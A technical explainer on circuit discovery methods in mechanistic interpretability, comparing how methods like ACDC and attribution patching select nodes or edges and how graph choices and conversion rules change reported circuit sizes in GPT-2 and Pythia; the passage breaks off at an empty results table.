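# Comparing circuit discovery methods that work at different granularities

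## What is a circuit, and what does its granularity consist of?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of a network, usually a small one, that researchers claim accounts for the network's behaviour on one task, such as adding two numbers or completing a certain kind of sentence. Finding the first circuits in language models took a lot of manual inspection, and several groups have since written algorithms, called circuit discovery methods, to automate the search.

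A circuit's granularity is the kind of unit it may keep or drop. Some discovery methods return a list of attention heads, some a list of connections between heads, and others a list of neurons. Each list may be a reasonable answer to which part of the model does the task, but because the lists contain different kinds of item, it is not obvious how to judge whether one is shorter or better than another.

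### The residual stream and the graph

The models studied here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

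The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Heads and MLPs read from it, compute something, and add the result back without erasing what was there. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the update for an attention layer as x + y, where x is the stream before the layer and y is the sum of what the layer's heads produced. If one follows these additions back to the start, the input to any component v turns out to be a plain sum:

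input(v) = embedding + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

The embedding is the vector the token position starts with, and a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of all the components before v. A head in layer 2 therefore adds its own term to what a head in layer 9 reads, even though six layers lie between them, so researchers can draw a line from every component to every later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that many works draw such lines between non-adjacent layers, although the software that runs the model only keeps a running total. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the result the factorized view of the transformer, which is mathematically equivalent to the ordinary view.

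Although the terms of the sum are separate, their effects are not fully independent. Before a component uses its input, the model rescales the whole sum (layer normalization) by a factor that depends on every term. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that removing one contribution can therefore amplify all the others.

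In a model's computational graph, the nodes are units, usually attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries the output of one node to the input of one later node. A circuit is a subgraph, specified by a list of nodes (a node circuit) or a list of edges (an edge circuit). Removing a node u means changing its term aᵤ in the input of every later component, whereas removing the edge from u to v means changing aᵤ only in the input of v. So an edge circuit can keep one of a head's connections and drop the rest, which a node circuit cannot do.

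### A task, an ablation and a score

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as

"When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"

and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure suffices: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads do the bulk of this in GPT-2 small. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect the repetition. Others pass that signal on to the end of the sentence, where a third group, the name mover heads, copies "Mary" to the output. The measure of success is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples the full model averaged 3.56.

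To test whether some part of the model matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest value. It is also arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Most later work uses counterfactual ablation, also known as resample ablation, which needs a second, altered input for each original. For the sentence above, Miller and colleagues give a partner of this form:

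"When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

One runs the model on the altered sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence and replaces the activations of the ablated parts with the stored ones. Because both sentences have the same grammar, the swap preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name and about the repetition. The choice of altered sentence therefore helps define the task. Another advantage is that the model produces the substituted values on some actual input, which is not true of zeros and often not true of averages.

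Faithfulness measures how closely the model behaves like the full model when everything outside the circuit undergoes ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the empty circuit, that is, the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model. Take the IOI circuit. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it scored 3.10. Wang and colleagues divided one by the other and reported 87%. Suppose the empty circuit had scored 0.5 (an invented figure). Then the formula gives 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%. The two versions differ little here because the invented baseline is small, but they are different quantities,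 and papers use both under the same name. Values above 1 also occur. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the correct name, and a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the model it came from.

### Three choices inside granularity

Granularity is better treated as three separate choices, because a method can be fine on one and coarse on another. Researchers often speak of it as a single scale from coarse to fine.

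The first is the choice of graph, which covers what nodes the model has, which connections join them, and whether the circuit selects nodes or edges. Graphs with the same nodes can still have different connections. An attention head uses its input to form a query (what to match from the current position), a key (what each position is matched on) and a value (what the head copies if the match succeeds). Some graphs give each head one incoming edge per earlier node, and others give it three, one each for the query, key and value (the Q/K/V split). The split might matter in IOI, for example, where the heads that pass on the repetition signal act on the queries of the name mover heads. A graph with a single edge per pair of heads cannot keep that connection without keeping the key and value connections too.

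Circuit graphs also differ in how they treat MLPs. Wang and colleagues used only attention heads as nodes and treated MLPs as part of the route between heads. Conmy and colleagues made the MLPs nodes. In the same model, an effect that passes from head A through an MLP to head B is therefore direct in the first graph and indirect in the second. Some work is finer-grained still and selects whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues say this approach is often intractable.

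Circuits also differ in the size of their units. A unit may be a whole layer, a head or MLP, a single neuron, or a learned feature. Learned features are directions in a model's activations that a second, separately trained network (commonly a sparse autoencoder) picks out in the hope that each stands for one concept. Smaller units make the search much larger. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) applied the same pruning technique to the language model BERT at several unit sizes. The part it pruned consists of 72 matrices, each 768 by 768. The search has 72 switches to set with one per matrix, 55,296 with one per neuron, and about 42 million with one per weight. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single dimension of any hidden vector, while other authors reserve it for the inner units of an MLP.

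The remaining choice is whether the circuit separates token positions. In Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, each node is a head at a particular position. A head that detects the repeated name belongs to the circuit at the second "John", and the test ablates that head at every other position. If a circuit does not separate positions, each head is included or excluded for the whole sentence. This choice greatly affects how small the circuit looks. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

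### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues tried to list every choice a researcher must make before a faithfulness score is meaningful, and found six. Three of these belong to granularity in the sense used above. Miller and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the units and the Q/K/V split.

| Choice | Options | Part of granularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Units ("granularity" in the narrow sense) | Heads and MLPs; queries, keys and values separately; neurons; learned features | Yes |
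| Component type | Nodes, edges, or paths from input to output | Yes |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or only specified ones | Yes |
| Ablation value | Zero, mean, noise, or the activation on another input | No |
| Direction | Destroy the original signal, or restore it in a run on the altered input | No |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it | No |

When they filled in this table for seven well-known studies, no two agreed on all six items.

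The three choices outside granularity also affect which circuit a method finds, so two results at the same granularity are not necessarily comparable. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program, so its computation is known. At each position, it reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in this model carries only information about token positions. That information is the same for every input, so counterfactual ablation of the edge changes nothing and the edge does not belong to the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information, so under that method the edge does belong. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things, with counterfactual ablation taking the positional information for granted.

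Direction and set interact with granularity. One can run the model on the original sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run it on the altered sentence and restore original activations at the circuit's nodes. Both procedures test whether the circuit is enough for the task. In the second, however, the restored signal can leave those nodes along any edge, including edges the circuit excludes. Only the first, with edge-level ablation, confines the original signal to the circuit.

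### What the methods select

The direct way to find a circuit is to ablate parts of the model and measure how its output changes. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it ablates the incoming edges one at a time. If an ablation shifts the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. This requires at least one run of the model per edge, and at this granularity even GPT-2 small has some 32,000 edges.

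Attribution patching avoids that cost with an approximation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of the edge from u to v is

(aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂input(v)

where a′ᵤ is the output of u on the altered input: how much the term would change, times how sensitive the result is to a change at v. The node version uses the sensitivity to u's output as a whole. By the chain rule, a node's signed score on one example is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. Thus a node can score near zero while two of its edges matter a good deal in opposite directions. EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several points between the altered and the original input.

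Two of the methods in the table below were developed for pruning and probing, well before anyone used them to look for circuits. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied how many heads a trained model could do without, and scored each head by the gradient of the loss with respect to a switch on its output. Cao and colleagues studied what linguistic knowledge a model already contains. They learned the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty for leaving too many on, and the mask-based methods that now work on edges developed from this approach.

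| Method | How it works | What it natively selects | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head importance scoring | Ranks heads by the gradient of the loss with respect to a switch on each | Attention heads | Michel and colleagues |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns a sparse mask by gradient descent | Weights, neurons or whole matrices | Cao and colleagues |
| ACDC | Ablates edges one by one from the output backwards and drops those below a threshold | Edges | Conmy and colleagues |
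| Node attribution patching | Estimates the effect of ablating each node from gradients | Nodes | Mueller and colleagues |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Makes the same estimate for each edge | Edges | Syed and colleagues |
| EAP-IG | Repeats the estimate at several steps and averages | Edges | Mueller and colleagues |
| Edge Pruning | Learns a sparse mask over edges | Edges | Mueller and colleagues, for mask-based methods in general |
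| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns a sparse mask over edges, ablating those with low mask values more often or more fully | Edges | Mueller and colleagues |
| Information flow routes | Keeps an edge if the source's output closely resembles the destination's input; involves no ablation | Edges | Mueller and colleagues |
| Sparse feature circuits | Scores learned features by attribution patching with integrated gradients | Learned features | Miller and colleagues for the unit, Mueller and colleagues for the scoring |

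The third column gives each method in its original form, but papers sometimes modify the methods they compare. When Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with the two older techniques, they used subnetwork probing to switch heads and MLPs on and off, and head importance scoring to rank query, key and value vectors and MLP outputs. They also replaced zeros with activations from an altered input, which makes head importance scoring the same as node attribution patching except for an absolute value sign. Miller and colleagues later rebuilt both techniques to score edges. Mueller and colleagues ran the integrated-gradients method on nodes as well as edges, and had to adapt information flow routes to their definition of a circuit. (Edin and colleagues describe that last method differently, as tracing attention patterns across layers.) A claim that ACDC beats subnetwork probing is therefore hard to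 interpret without knowing which version of subnetwork probing was tested.

Suppose two groups study IOI in GPT-2 small. One uses head importance scoring and reports a circuit of 20 heads. The other uses ACDC and reports a circuit of 500 edges. Both circuits reach a faithfulness of 0.85. These counts don't show which circuit is smaller, because keeping a head also means keeping some of the edges attached to it, and the first group has not said which. The second group's 500 edges might touch 30 heads or 130.

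## How many edges does the same model have in different graphs?

The relative size of a 500-edge circuit depends on the graph. In one common graph of GPT-2 small, 500 edges are 1.5% of the total, and in another they are 4.3%, although the two graphs have the same nodes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that no model has a unique graph. One could even make every addition and multiplication a node, and the graph would then have at least as many nodes as the model has parameters. Even with heads and MLPs as the nodes, researchers still have to decide which of them to connect, and with how many edges.

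### Counting what each component reads

In a model with L layers, each with H heads and one MLP, the usual rule connects every component to every later one. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) calls the resulting graph of GPT-2 medium "nearly-dense", because the only pairs without an edge are heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and can't read each other's output. In the GPT-2 models, the MLP runs after the heads in its layer, so it also reads their output.

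The total is easiest to find by asking how many earlier outputs each component reads. A head in layer ℓ reads the embedding and everything from the ℓ − 1 layers before it, each of which has H + 1 components. That makes

1 + (ℓ − 1)(H + 1)

outputs. Summing over all the layers gives

S = L + (H + 1) · L(L − 1)/2

which counts the earlier outputs for one head per layer. There are H heads per layer, so the heads receive qHS edges in total, where q is 3 with the Q/K/V split and 1 without it. Each MLP reads what the heads of its layer read plus those H heads, which adds up to S + LH. The model's final output reads the embedding and every component, which is 1 + L(H + 1). So

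edges = qHS + (S + LH) + 1 + L(H + 1)

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so S = 12 + 13 · 66 = 870.

| Edges into | Formula | With the Q/K/V split | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | qHS | 31,320 | 10,440 |
| MLPs | S + LH | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Final output | 1 + L(H + 1) | 157 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 | 11,611 |

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2, and the block-by-block sum in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives the same total for a model of this shape. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) has only 28,512 candidate edges because it considers only edges from head to head, with the split (3 edges for each of 144 pairs of heads, over 66 pairs of layers). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports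 that giving every token position its own nodes raises the count to about 593,000 on IOI sentences.

The largest term grows roughly with the square of both L and H, so doubling both multiplies the number of edges by about 16. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,592,881 edges with the split. This matters for any method that runs the model once per edge. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* uses one such method to check faster, gradient-based ones, but only on GPT-2, because the larger models in the study have on the order of a million edges. Dropping the split would cut the number of runs by nearly two thirds.

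### What the split does to a circuit's size

A circuit of 1,000 edges is 3.1% of the split graph and 8.6% of the unsplit one. The conversion between the two graphs depends on the circuit, so multiplying by the ratio of their total edge counts (about 2.8) does not work in general.

Suppose the circuit comes from the unsplit graph, and 900 of its 1,000 edges enter heads while the other 100 enter MLPs or the final output. Each of the 900 combines a query, a key and a value connection, and the task may need one, two or all three. The other 100 are the same in both graphs, so the circuit could have anywhere from 1,000 to 2,800 edges in the split graph, or 3.1% to 8.6% of the total. The unsplit result can't narrow this range, because each ablation of an edge into a head changed all three inputs at once.

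Converting split edges to unsplit edges is just as imprecise. The 900 split edges that lead into heads might connect 900 different pairs of components, or only 300 pairs with three edges each. Including the circuit's other 100 edges, the merged circuit has between 400 and 1,000 edges, or 3.4% to 8.6% of the unsplit graph. Unless the original circuit included all three connections for every pair it joined, the merged circuit also contains connections that the original search had dropped.

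Two graphs of the same model can have the same number of edges but different structures. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a small two-layer transformer, which matches the formula for L = 2 and H = 1 without the split. When the paper makes the query and key computations into nodes, it counts 23 edges, which is also what the formula gives with the split. But the paper's graph has no separate edges for the values. Instead, each term that an attention block reads through its values becomes a separate output of that block. The second block therefore has three outputs rather than one, and later components have more to read. The totals match only because the model has two layers. With a third layer, the formula would give 46 edges and the paper's method would give 59.

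### Parallel blocks, and a larger model with a smaller graph

Some models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, then add both outputs to the residual stream. The MLP therefore can't read the output of the heads in its own layer, so the LH term disappears and the MLPs receive only S edges.

Pythia, a family of open language models, works this way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models without the Q/K/V split. Each model saw a random sequence of words, then the beginning of that sequence again, and had to continue it by copying the next token. The formula with q = 1 and parallel blocks reproduces all five graph totals they list. The table shows the circuits they used to choose each model's pruning threshold.

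| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | S | Edges in graph | Edges in circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 141 | 1,324 | 436 | 32.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 870 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 12.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 4,716 | 80,581 | 3,444 | 4.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 1,096 | 10,009 | 939 | 9.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 4,716 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2.6% |

For Pythia-160M, the sum is 12 · 870 + 870 + 157 = 11,467. The model has the same shape as GPT-2 small, but its graph has 144 fewer edges than the unsplit GPT-2 graph because none of its 144 heads can feed the MLP in the same layer. Software that treated Pythia as a sequential model would include those 144 edges, although they carry nothing. A sound method would prune them all, so the circuit would be the same but would make up a slightly smaller percentage of the graph's edges.

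Pythia-1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M but about an eighth of the edges. The formula uses only the numbers of layers and heads, and Pythia-1B has fewer of both, with 128 heads in total against 384. Its extra parameters make its components larger (its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, against 1,024), which doesn't affect the number of edges.

As a result, the Pythia-1B circuit is more than twice as large as the Pythia-410M circuit by percentage of edges, but less than a third as large by edge count. Part of the gap in counts might come from the pruning thresholds, which Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. They also extracted circuits at the next looser and the next stricter threshold. Over that range, Pythia-1B has 551 to 1,425 edges and Pythia-410M has 2,073 to 5,949, so the Pythia-1B circuit remains smaller by count. The percentage ranges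 overlap, at 5.5% to 14.2% for Pythia-1B and 2.6% to 7.4% for Pythia-410M.

The first three rows contain a similar trap. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M the share falls from 32.9% to 4.3%, which looks like a circuit that becomes more compact as the model grows. In fact the circuit grows almost eightfold. The share falls because the graph grows about sixty-fold. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B do have the same denominator, so between those two a lower percentage really means fewer edges. (The two circuits are still not equally good. The output of the Pythia-1.4B circuit is further from the full model's, with a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, of 0.50 against 0.29.)

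Reporting only counts would not help either, because an edge in Pythia-1B carries the output of a larger component than an edge in Pythia-410M. A reader needs the count, the total number of edges in the graph, and the rules used to calculate that total.

### What else changes with the graph

The choice of graph also limits what a method can find. Induction heads, for example, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This requires information at each position about the previous token, which an earlier head supplies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests query, key and value connections separately and finds that one previous-token head in GPT-2 ranks highest among the heads that write to each induction head's keys. This explains most of how the pair works. An unsplit graph would show only an edge between the two heads, without showing that it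 runs through the keys.

An unsplit search may also miss the edge altogether, because under attribution patching, opposite effects can cancel within an unsplit edge just as they can within a node. If an earlier head helps through the keys and hurts through the values, the method may drop the whole edge, even though it would have kept both parts if it had scored them separately.

Which effects count as direct also depends on how one draws the residual stream, and Conmy and colleagues note that the model's computation alone doesn't determine this choice. One can draw GPT-2 small's running total literally, with a node for the stream after each addition. Each layer then has 28 edges without the split: 12 from the stream into the heads, 12 from the heads back into the stream, and four for the MLP and the stream itself. The whole model has 337 edges.

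This graph describes the same computation as the one with 11,611 edges, but it joins only neighbours, so it can't isolate an interaction. Suppose a head in layer 9 uses the output of a head in layer 2. The all-to-earlier graph has an edge for this, and one can ablate that edge alone. In the graph with 337 edges, the signal passes along the stream through layers 3 to 8, perhaps without any component using or changing it, and cutting the stream anywhere in between also removes what every earlier component wrote. A graph that separates whole paths is the other extreme. Even without the split, GPT-2 small has (2 · 13)¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷.

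One could instead leave out the stream nodes and keep only the edges of the all-to-earlier graph that join adjacent layers. Conmy and colleagues draw the IOI circuit this way, but only to keep the picture legible, and their search covered the longer edges too. In a model with L layers, only 2/L of the pairs of layers are adjacent, so for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, this would discard five sixths of the edges between heads.

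Bayat Makou and colleagues report that edges which skip at least one layer make up 62.2% of the circuit in Pythia-70M and 88.7% in Pythia-410M. A random selection of edges would give similar figures, since 67% of layer pairs are non-adjacent in a model with 6 layers and 92% in one with 24, so these results are not strong evidence for long connections. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* compares linked heads in GPT-2 with all the pairs that could have been linked. The median distance is five layers for linked heads and four for all possible pairs, and the proportion of pairs with a link roughly doubles with distance. So, at least between heads in this one model, long connections are more common than the number of available pairs would explain.

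Wei and colleagues tested a restricted graph, mainly to save memory. Their method, DiscoGP, learns which weights and edges of a model to keep, and they applied it to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. In one variant, attention heads could read only from the current and previous layers, while MLPs could still read from all earlier ones. By their formula, this restriction would reduce the number of edges in a model of GPT-2 small's shape from 32,491 to 12,403. A stricter variant also removed the MLPs' inputs from layers before the previous one. The table gives test accuracy for three of their tasks.

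| Task and model | All earlier layers | Heads restricted | Heads and MLPs restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing, HuBERT | 96.9% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Vowels, HuBERT | 89.2% | 84.5% | 42.2% |
| Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 85.6% | 90.0% | 53.9% |
| Consonants, HuBERT | 79.4% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the older inputs to heads can be safely removed but those to MLPs can't. The claim about MLPs is convincing for the harder tasks. The claim about heads is less convincing, given the eight points lost on consonants, and it concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness. Many of their circuits score higher than the full pretrained model with the same kind of output layer, so the search is probably finding good classifiers inside the model as well as recovering what the model did. A circuit that performs well without the older inputs to heads therefore doesn't show that the original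 model didn't use them.

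## How is a node circuit turned into an edge circuit?

A node circuit lists heads and MLPs but no connections, so comparing its size with that of an edge circuit requires a rule for which edges to count. Researchers use two rules. The outgoing-edge rule, which Mueller and colleagues adopted for MIB, counts every edge that leaves a kept node, wherever it goes. The both-ends rule counts an edge only if the circuit keeps the nodes at both ends. Conmy and colleagues used this rule to convert the results of subnetwork probing and head importance scoring into edges so that they could compare both techniques with ACDC.

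The choice doesn't affect how the circuit behaves under edge ablation, but it can change the circuit's size by a factor of 70.

### Why the behaviour is the same

For the same node circuit, the outgoing-edge rule keeps every edge that the both-ends rule keeps, plus every edge from a kept node to a dropped one. During the test, each edge outside the circuit carries its source node's output on the altered input, which the researchers stored beforehand.

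In the outgoing-edge version, the edge from u to w is intact, so w receives the real output of u and may compute something new. But w is a dropped node, so none of its outgoing edges belong to the circuit. They all carry the stored output of w, and no other component receives the new one. In the both-ends version, the edge from u to w is also ablated, so w computes something else, but again no other component receives it.

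In both versions, every kept node therefore receives the live outputs of earlier kept nodes and the stored outputs of earlier dropped nodes. The earliest kept node has the same input in both, so it has the same output, and the same is true of each later kept node in turn, up to the model's final output. Layer normalization doesn't change this, because the sums it rescales are identical.

The argument also works for zeros, averages, or any other replacement value fixed in advance. It requires that the final output count as a kept node, since the both-ends rule would otherwise cut every edge into it. It also covers the ordinary node-level test, which overwrites the output of each dropped node directly. All three procedures give the same faithfulness score, so measuring faithfulness cannot show which conversion rule is better.

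### Why the size is different

For example, a circuit in GPT-2 small with the Q/K/V split could have four nodes: the input (the embedding), one head in layer 0, one head in layer 11 and the final output. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Source of the edges | Outgoing-edge rule | Both-ends rule |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 445 | 7 |
| Head in layer 0 | 409 | 4 |
| Head in layer 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 856 | 12 |

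The input has 445 outgoing edges, of which 432 go to the query, key and value of the 144 heads, 12 to the MLPs and one to the final output. Only seven of them end at a kept node (three at each of the two kept heads and one at the output). The layer-0 head has three edges to the layer-11 head and one to the output, and the layer-11 head has one to the output. The other 844 edges in the outgoing-edge version end at nodes outside the circuit. The circuit contains 2.6% of the graph's 32,491 edges under the outgoing-edge rule and 0.04% under the both-ends rule.

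By the outgoing-edge rule, the cost of a head depends only on its layer. A head in layer l sends 36 edges to the heads of each later layer (12 heads with three inputs each) and one to each later layer's MLP. It also sends one edge to the MLP in its own layer and one to the final output. With 11 − l later layers, that comes to

37(11 − l) + 2

| Layer of the head | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
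| Edges counted | 409 | 298 | 187 | 76 | 39 | 2 |

An MLP adds one fewer edge to a circuit than a head in the same layer. A head in layer 0 adds about 204 times as many edges as a head in layer 11, regardless of how much either contributes to the task. If two methods found node circuits with the same number of heads and the same faithfulness, the one whose heads were in earlier layers would therefore appear to have found a much larger circuit.

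Under the both-ends rule, the number of edges a head adds depends on which other nodes are in the circuit. An early head adds no more edges than a late one if both connect to the same number of kept nodes. If one keeps a tenth of a model's nodes at random, the outgoing-edge rule counts about a tenth of the model's edges, while the both-ends rule counts about a hundredth, because both ends of an edge must be among the kept nodes. The relative gap between the rules is therefore widest for small circuits, the kind researchers look for, and disappears when the circuit is the whole model.

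In the earlier IOI example, one group has a circuit of 20 heads and the other has a circuit of 500 edges. If the 20-head circuit includes the input and the output but no MLPs, it has at least 781 edges by the outgoing-edge rule, when its heads are as late as possible, and at most 8,329, when they are as early as possible. It is therefore larger than the 500-edge circuit wherever its heads are. By the both-ends rule, it has between 369 and 627 edges, depending on how many of its heads share a layer, so either circuit could be the smaller one.

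### A conclusion that depends on the rule

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model completes the documentation of Python functions by predicting the right variable name. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had already worked out by hand which eight heads do this. To compare the two results, Conmy and colleagues counted the eight-head circuit as 464 edges, which they describe as including all connections between the given heads.

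That description matches the both-ends rule, but that rule gives 126 edges for these eight heads, not 464. The outgoing-edge rule gives 465, so the 464 edges are probably an outgoing-edge count with one edge missing. Both the 126 and the 465 include three extra edges inside each head, which ACDC's software counts and which Miller and colleagues say their own software leaves out. These extra edges are also why ACDC's total for GPT-2 small is 32,923 and not 32,491.

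Conmy and colleagues call one of the ACDC circuits, which has 258 edges, more specific than the set of eight heads, but under the both-ends rule it is twice as large as the eight-head circuit. They report that another, with 98 edges, has 79% fewer edges than the eight-head circuit, but the reduction is only 22% under the both-ends rule. Both ACDC circuits have lower KL divergence from the full model's output, at 0.33 and 0.67 against 0.83 for the eight heads. The 98-edge circuit is therefore both smaller and closer to the full model's output than the eight-head circuit under either rule.

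### What MIB charges for

Mueller and colleagues treat "including a node as equivalent to including all of its outgoing edges". They measure a circuit's size by summing its edges, each weighted by the fraction of its source node's dimensions that the circuit keeps. If the circuit keeps whole nodes, every weight is 1 and the size is the number of outgoing edges from those nodes.

The definition of this measure makes no exception for edges into dropped nodes or edges that leave the input. Read literally, it gives the four-node circuit 856 edges, more than half of which come from the input. A whole-node circuit can't avoid these input edges, because every working circuit has to include at least part of the input for anything from the original sentence to reach the rest of the model. If the benchmark exempted the input, the same circuit would have 411 edges. How the benchmark handles the input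 in practice would have to be checked in its code.

Some indirect evidence suggests that edges into dropped nodes count toward a circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues run node attribution patching only on single dimensions, never on whole heads or MLPs, because even one whole component would exceed the limit for the smallest circuits. That limit is 0.1% of the model's edges, or 32 edges in GPT-2 small. Under the outgoing-edge rule, a head in layer 10 already adds 39 edges, so only the components of layer 11 would fit. Under the both-ends rule, a circuit of the input, any one head and the output has just five edges, well within the limit. Their reason for using single dimensions therefore makes sense only if edges into dropped nodes are counted.

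There are reasons to count all of a node's outgoing edges, including dead ends that lead to nodes outside the circuit. A node method tests a component's whole output at once, so it provides no evidence that any particular outgoing edge is unnecessary. Counting them all also gives each node a fixed number of edges, which makes it easy to go down a ranked list of nodes and stop at the edge limit. And the measure counts every edge in the circuit whichever kind of method selected it, so edge circuits can have dead ends too. Mueller and colleagues note that a circuit built from the highest-scoring edges often contains no complete path from input to output.

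Still, a node circuit converted by the outgoing-edge rule has to include any dead ends, which an edge method can leave out. The list of kept nodes is enough to identify every dead end without running the model, and deleting them all turns the outgoing-edge version into the both-ends version. Conmy and colleagues did a similar clean-up at the other end of the graph when they deleted every edge of one IOI circuit that didn't lie on a path from the input. Their deletion is safe under counterfactual ablation, because a node that receives nothing from the original sentence has the same output as on the altered one. The both-ends count seems more reasonable for comparing the sizes of node and edge circuits, since it measures the smallest set of edges guaranteed to behave like the node circuit without further tests.

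### Edges that a node method can't rank

The task may not need every edge that joins two kept nodes, and Miller and colleagues object to the both-ends rule for this reason. Two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not, so a method that scores only nodes may be unable to rank the edges correctly.

Suppose that heads A and B each read the input and write something useful to the output, and that B doesn't use what A writes. The correct circuit runs from the input to the output through A and, separately, through B. A node method correctly gives both heads high scores. But once the circuit contains both heads, the both-ends rule also adds the edge from A to B. The rule in effect gives each edge the lower of its two ends' scores, so no choice of node scores can rank the edge from A to B below all the correct edges.

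The outgoing-edge rule has the same problem, but worse. It gives each edge the score of its source, so when A enters the circuit, every edge that leaves A enters too, including the edge to B, even if B is not yet in the circuit.

Converting a node circuit into an edge circuit is difficult because node scores contain too little information about individual edges. In the version that Conmy and colleagues used, head importance scoring gives GPT-2 small 444 scores, three for each head and one for each MLP, and these scores must determine the order of more than 32,000 edges. Important edges can also be missed. If the effects of a node's important edges cancel out, the node may drop out of the circuit along with those edges.

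Miller and colleagues avoided the conversion by having each method score edges from the start. Their version of subnetwork probing learns one switch per edge, whereas Conmy and colleagues' version learned one per node. Their version of head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which makes it nearly the same as edge attribution patching.

This takes little computation for gradient methods, which can score all the edges together, but it is more demanding for methods that learn switches. Mueller and colleagues couldn't run one such method, uniform gradient sampling, on their larger models because it needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

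### The comparisons of 2023

Conmy and colleagues tested how well ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring recover already known circuits on five tasks. Three were IOI, the Python documentation task (called Docstring) and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue it with a number above 17. The other two used tiny models produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. X-Proportion computes the fraction of x's, and Reverse reverses a list.

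For each task, they labelled every edge as inside or outside the known circuit. They then ran each method at many settings, from strict to lenient. At each setting, they recorded the share of the circuit's edges that the method found and the share of the other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve is 1 if some setting finds all the correct edges with no wrong ones, and about 0.5 if the method ranks edges at random.

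Two of the three methods score nodes, so Conmy and colleagues repeated the comparison with nodes instead of edges, which they considered fairer to those two. The table gives the areas with counterfactual ablation. The methods' objective was to match either the full model's output distribution (measured by KL divergence) or the task's own measure of success.

| Task | Measure | ACDC, edges | Subnetwork probing, edges | Head importance, edges | ACDC, nodes | Subnetwork probing, nodes | Head importance, nodes |
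|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
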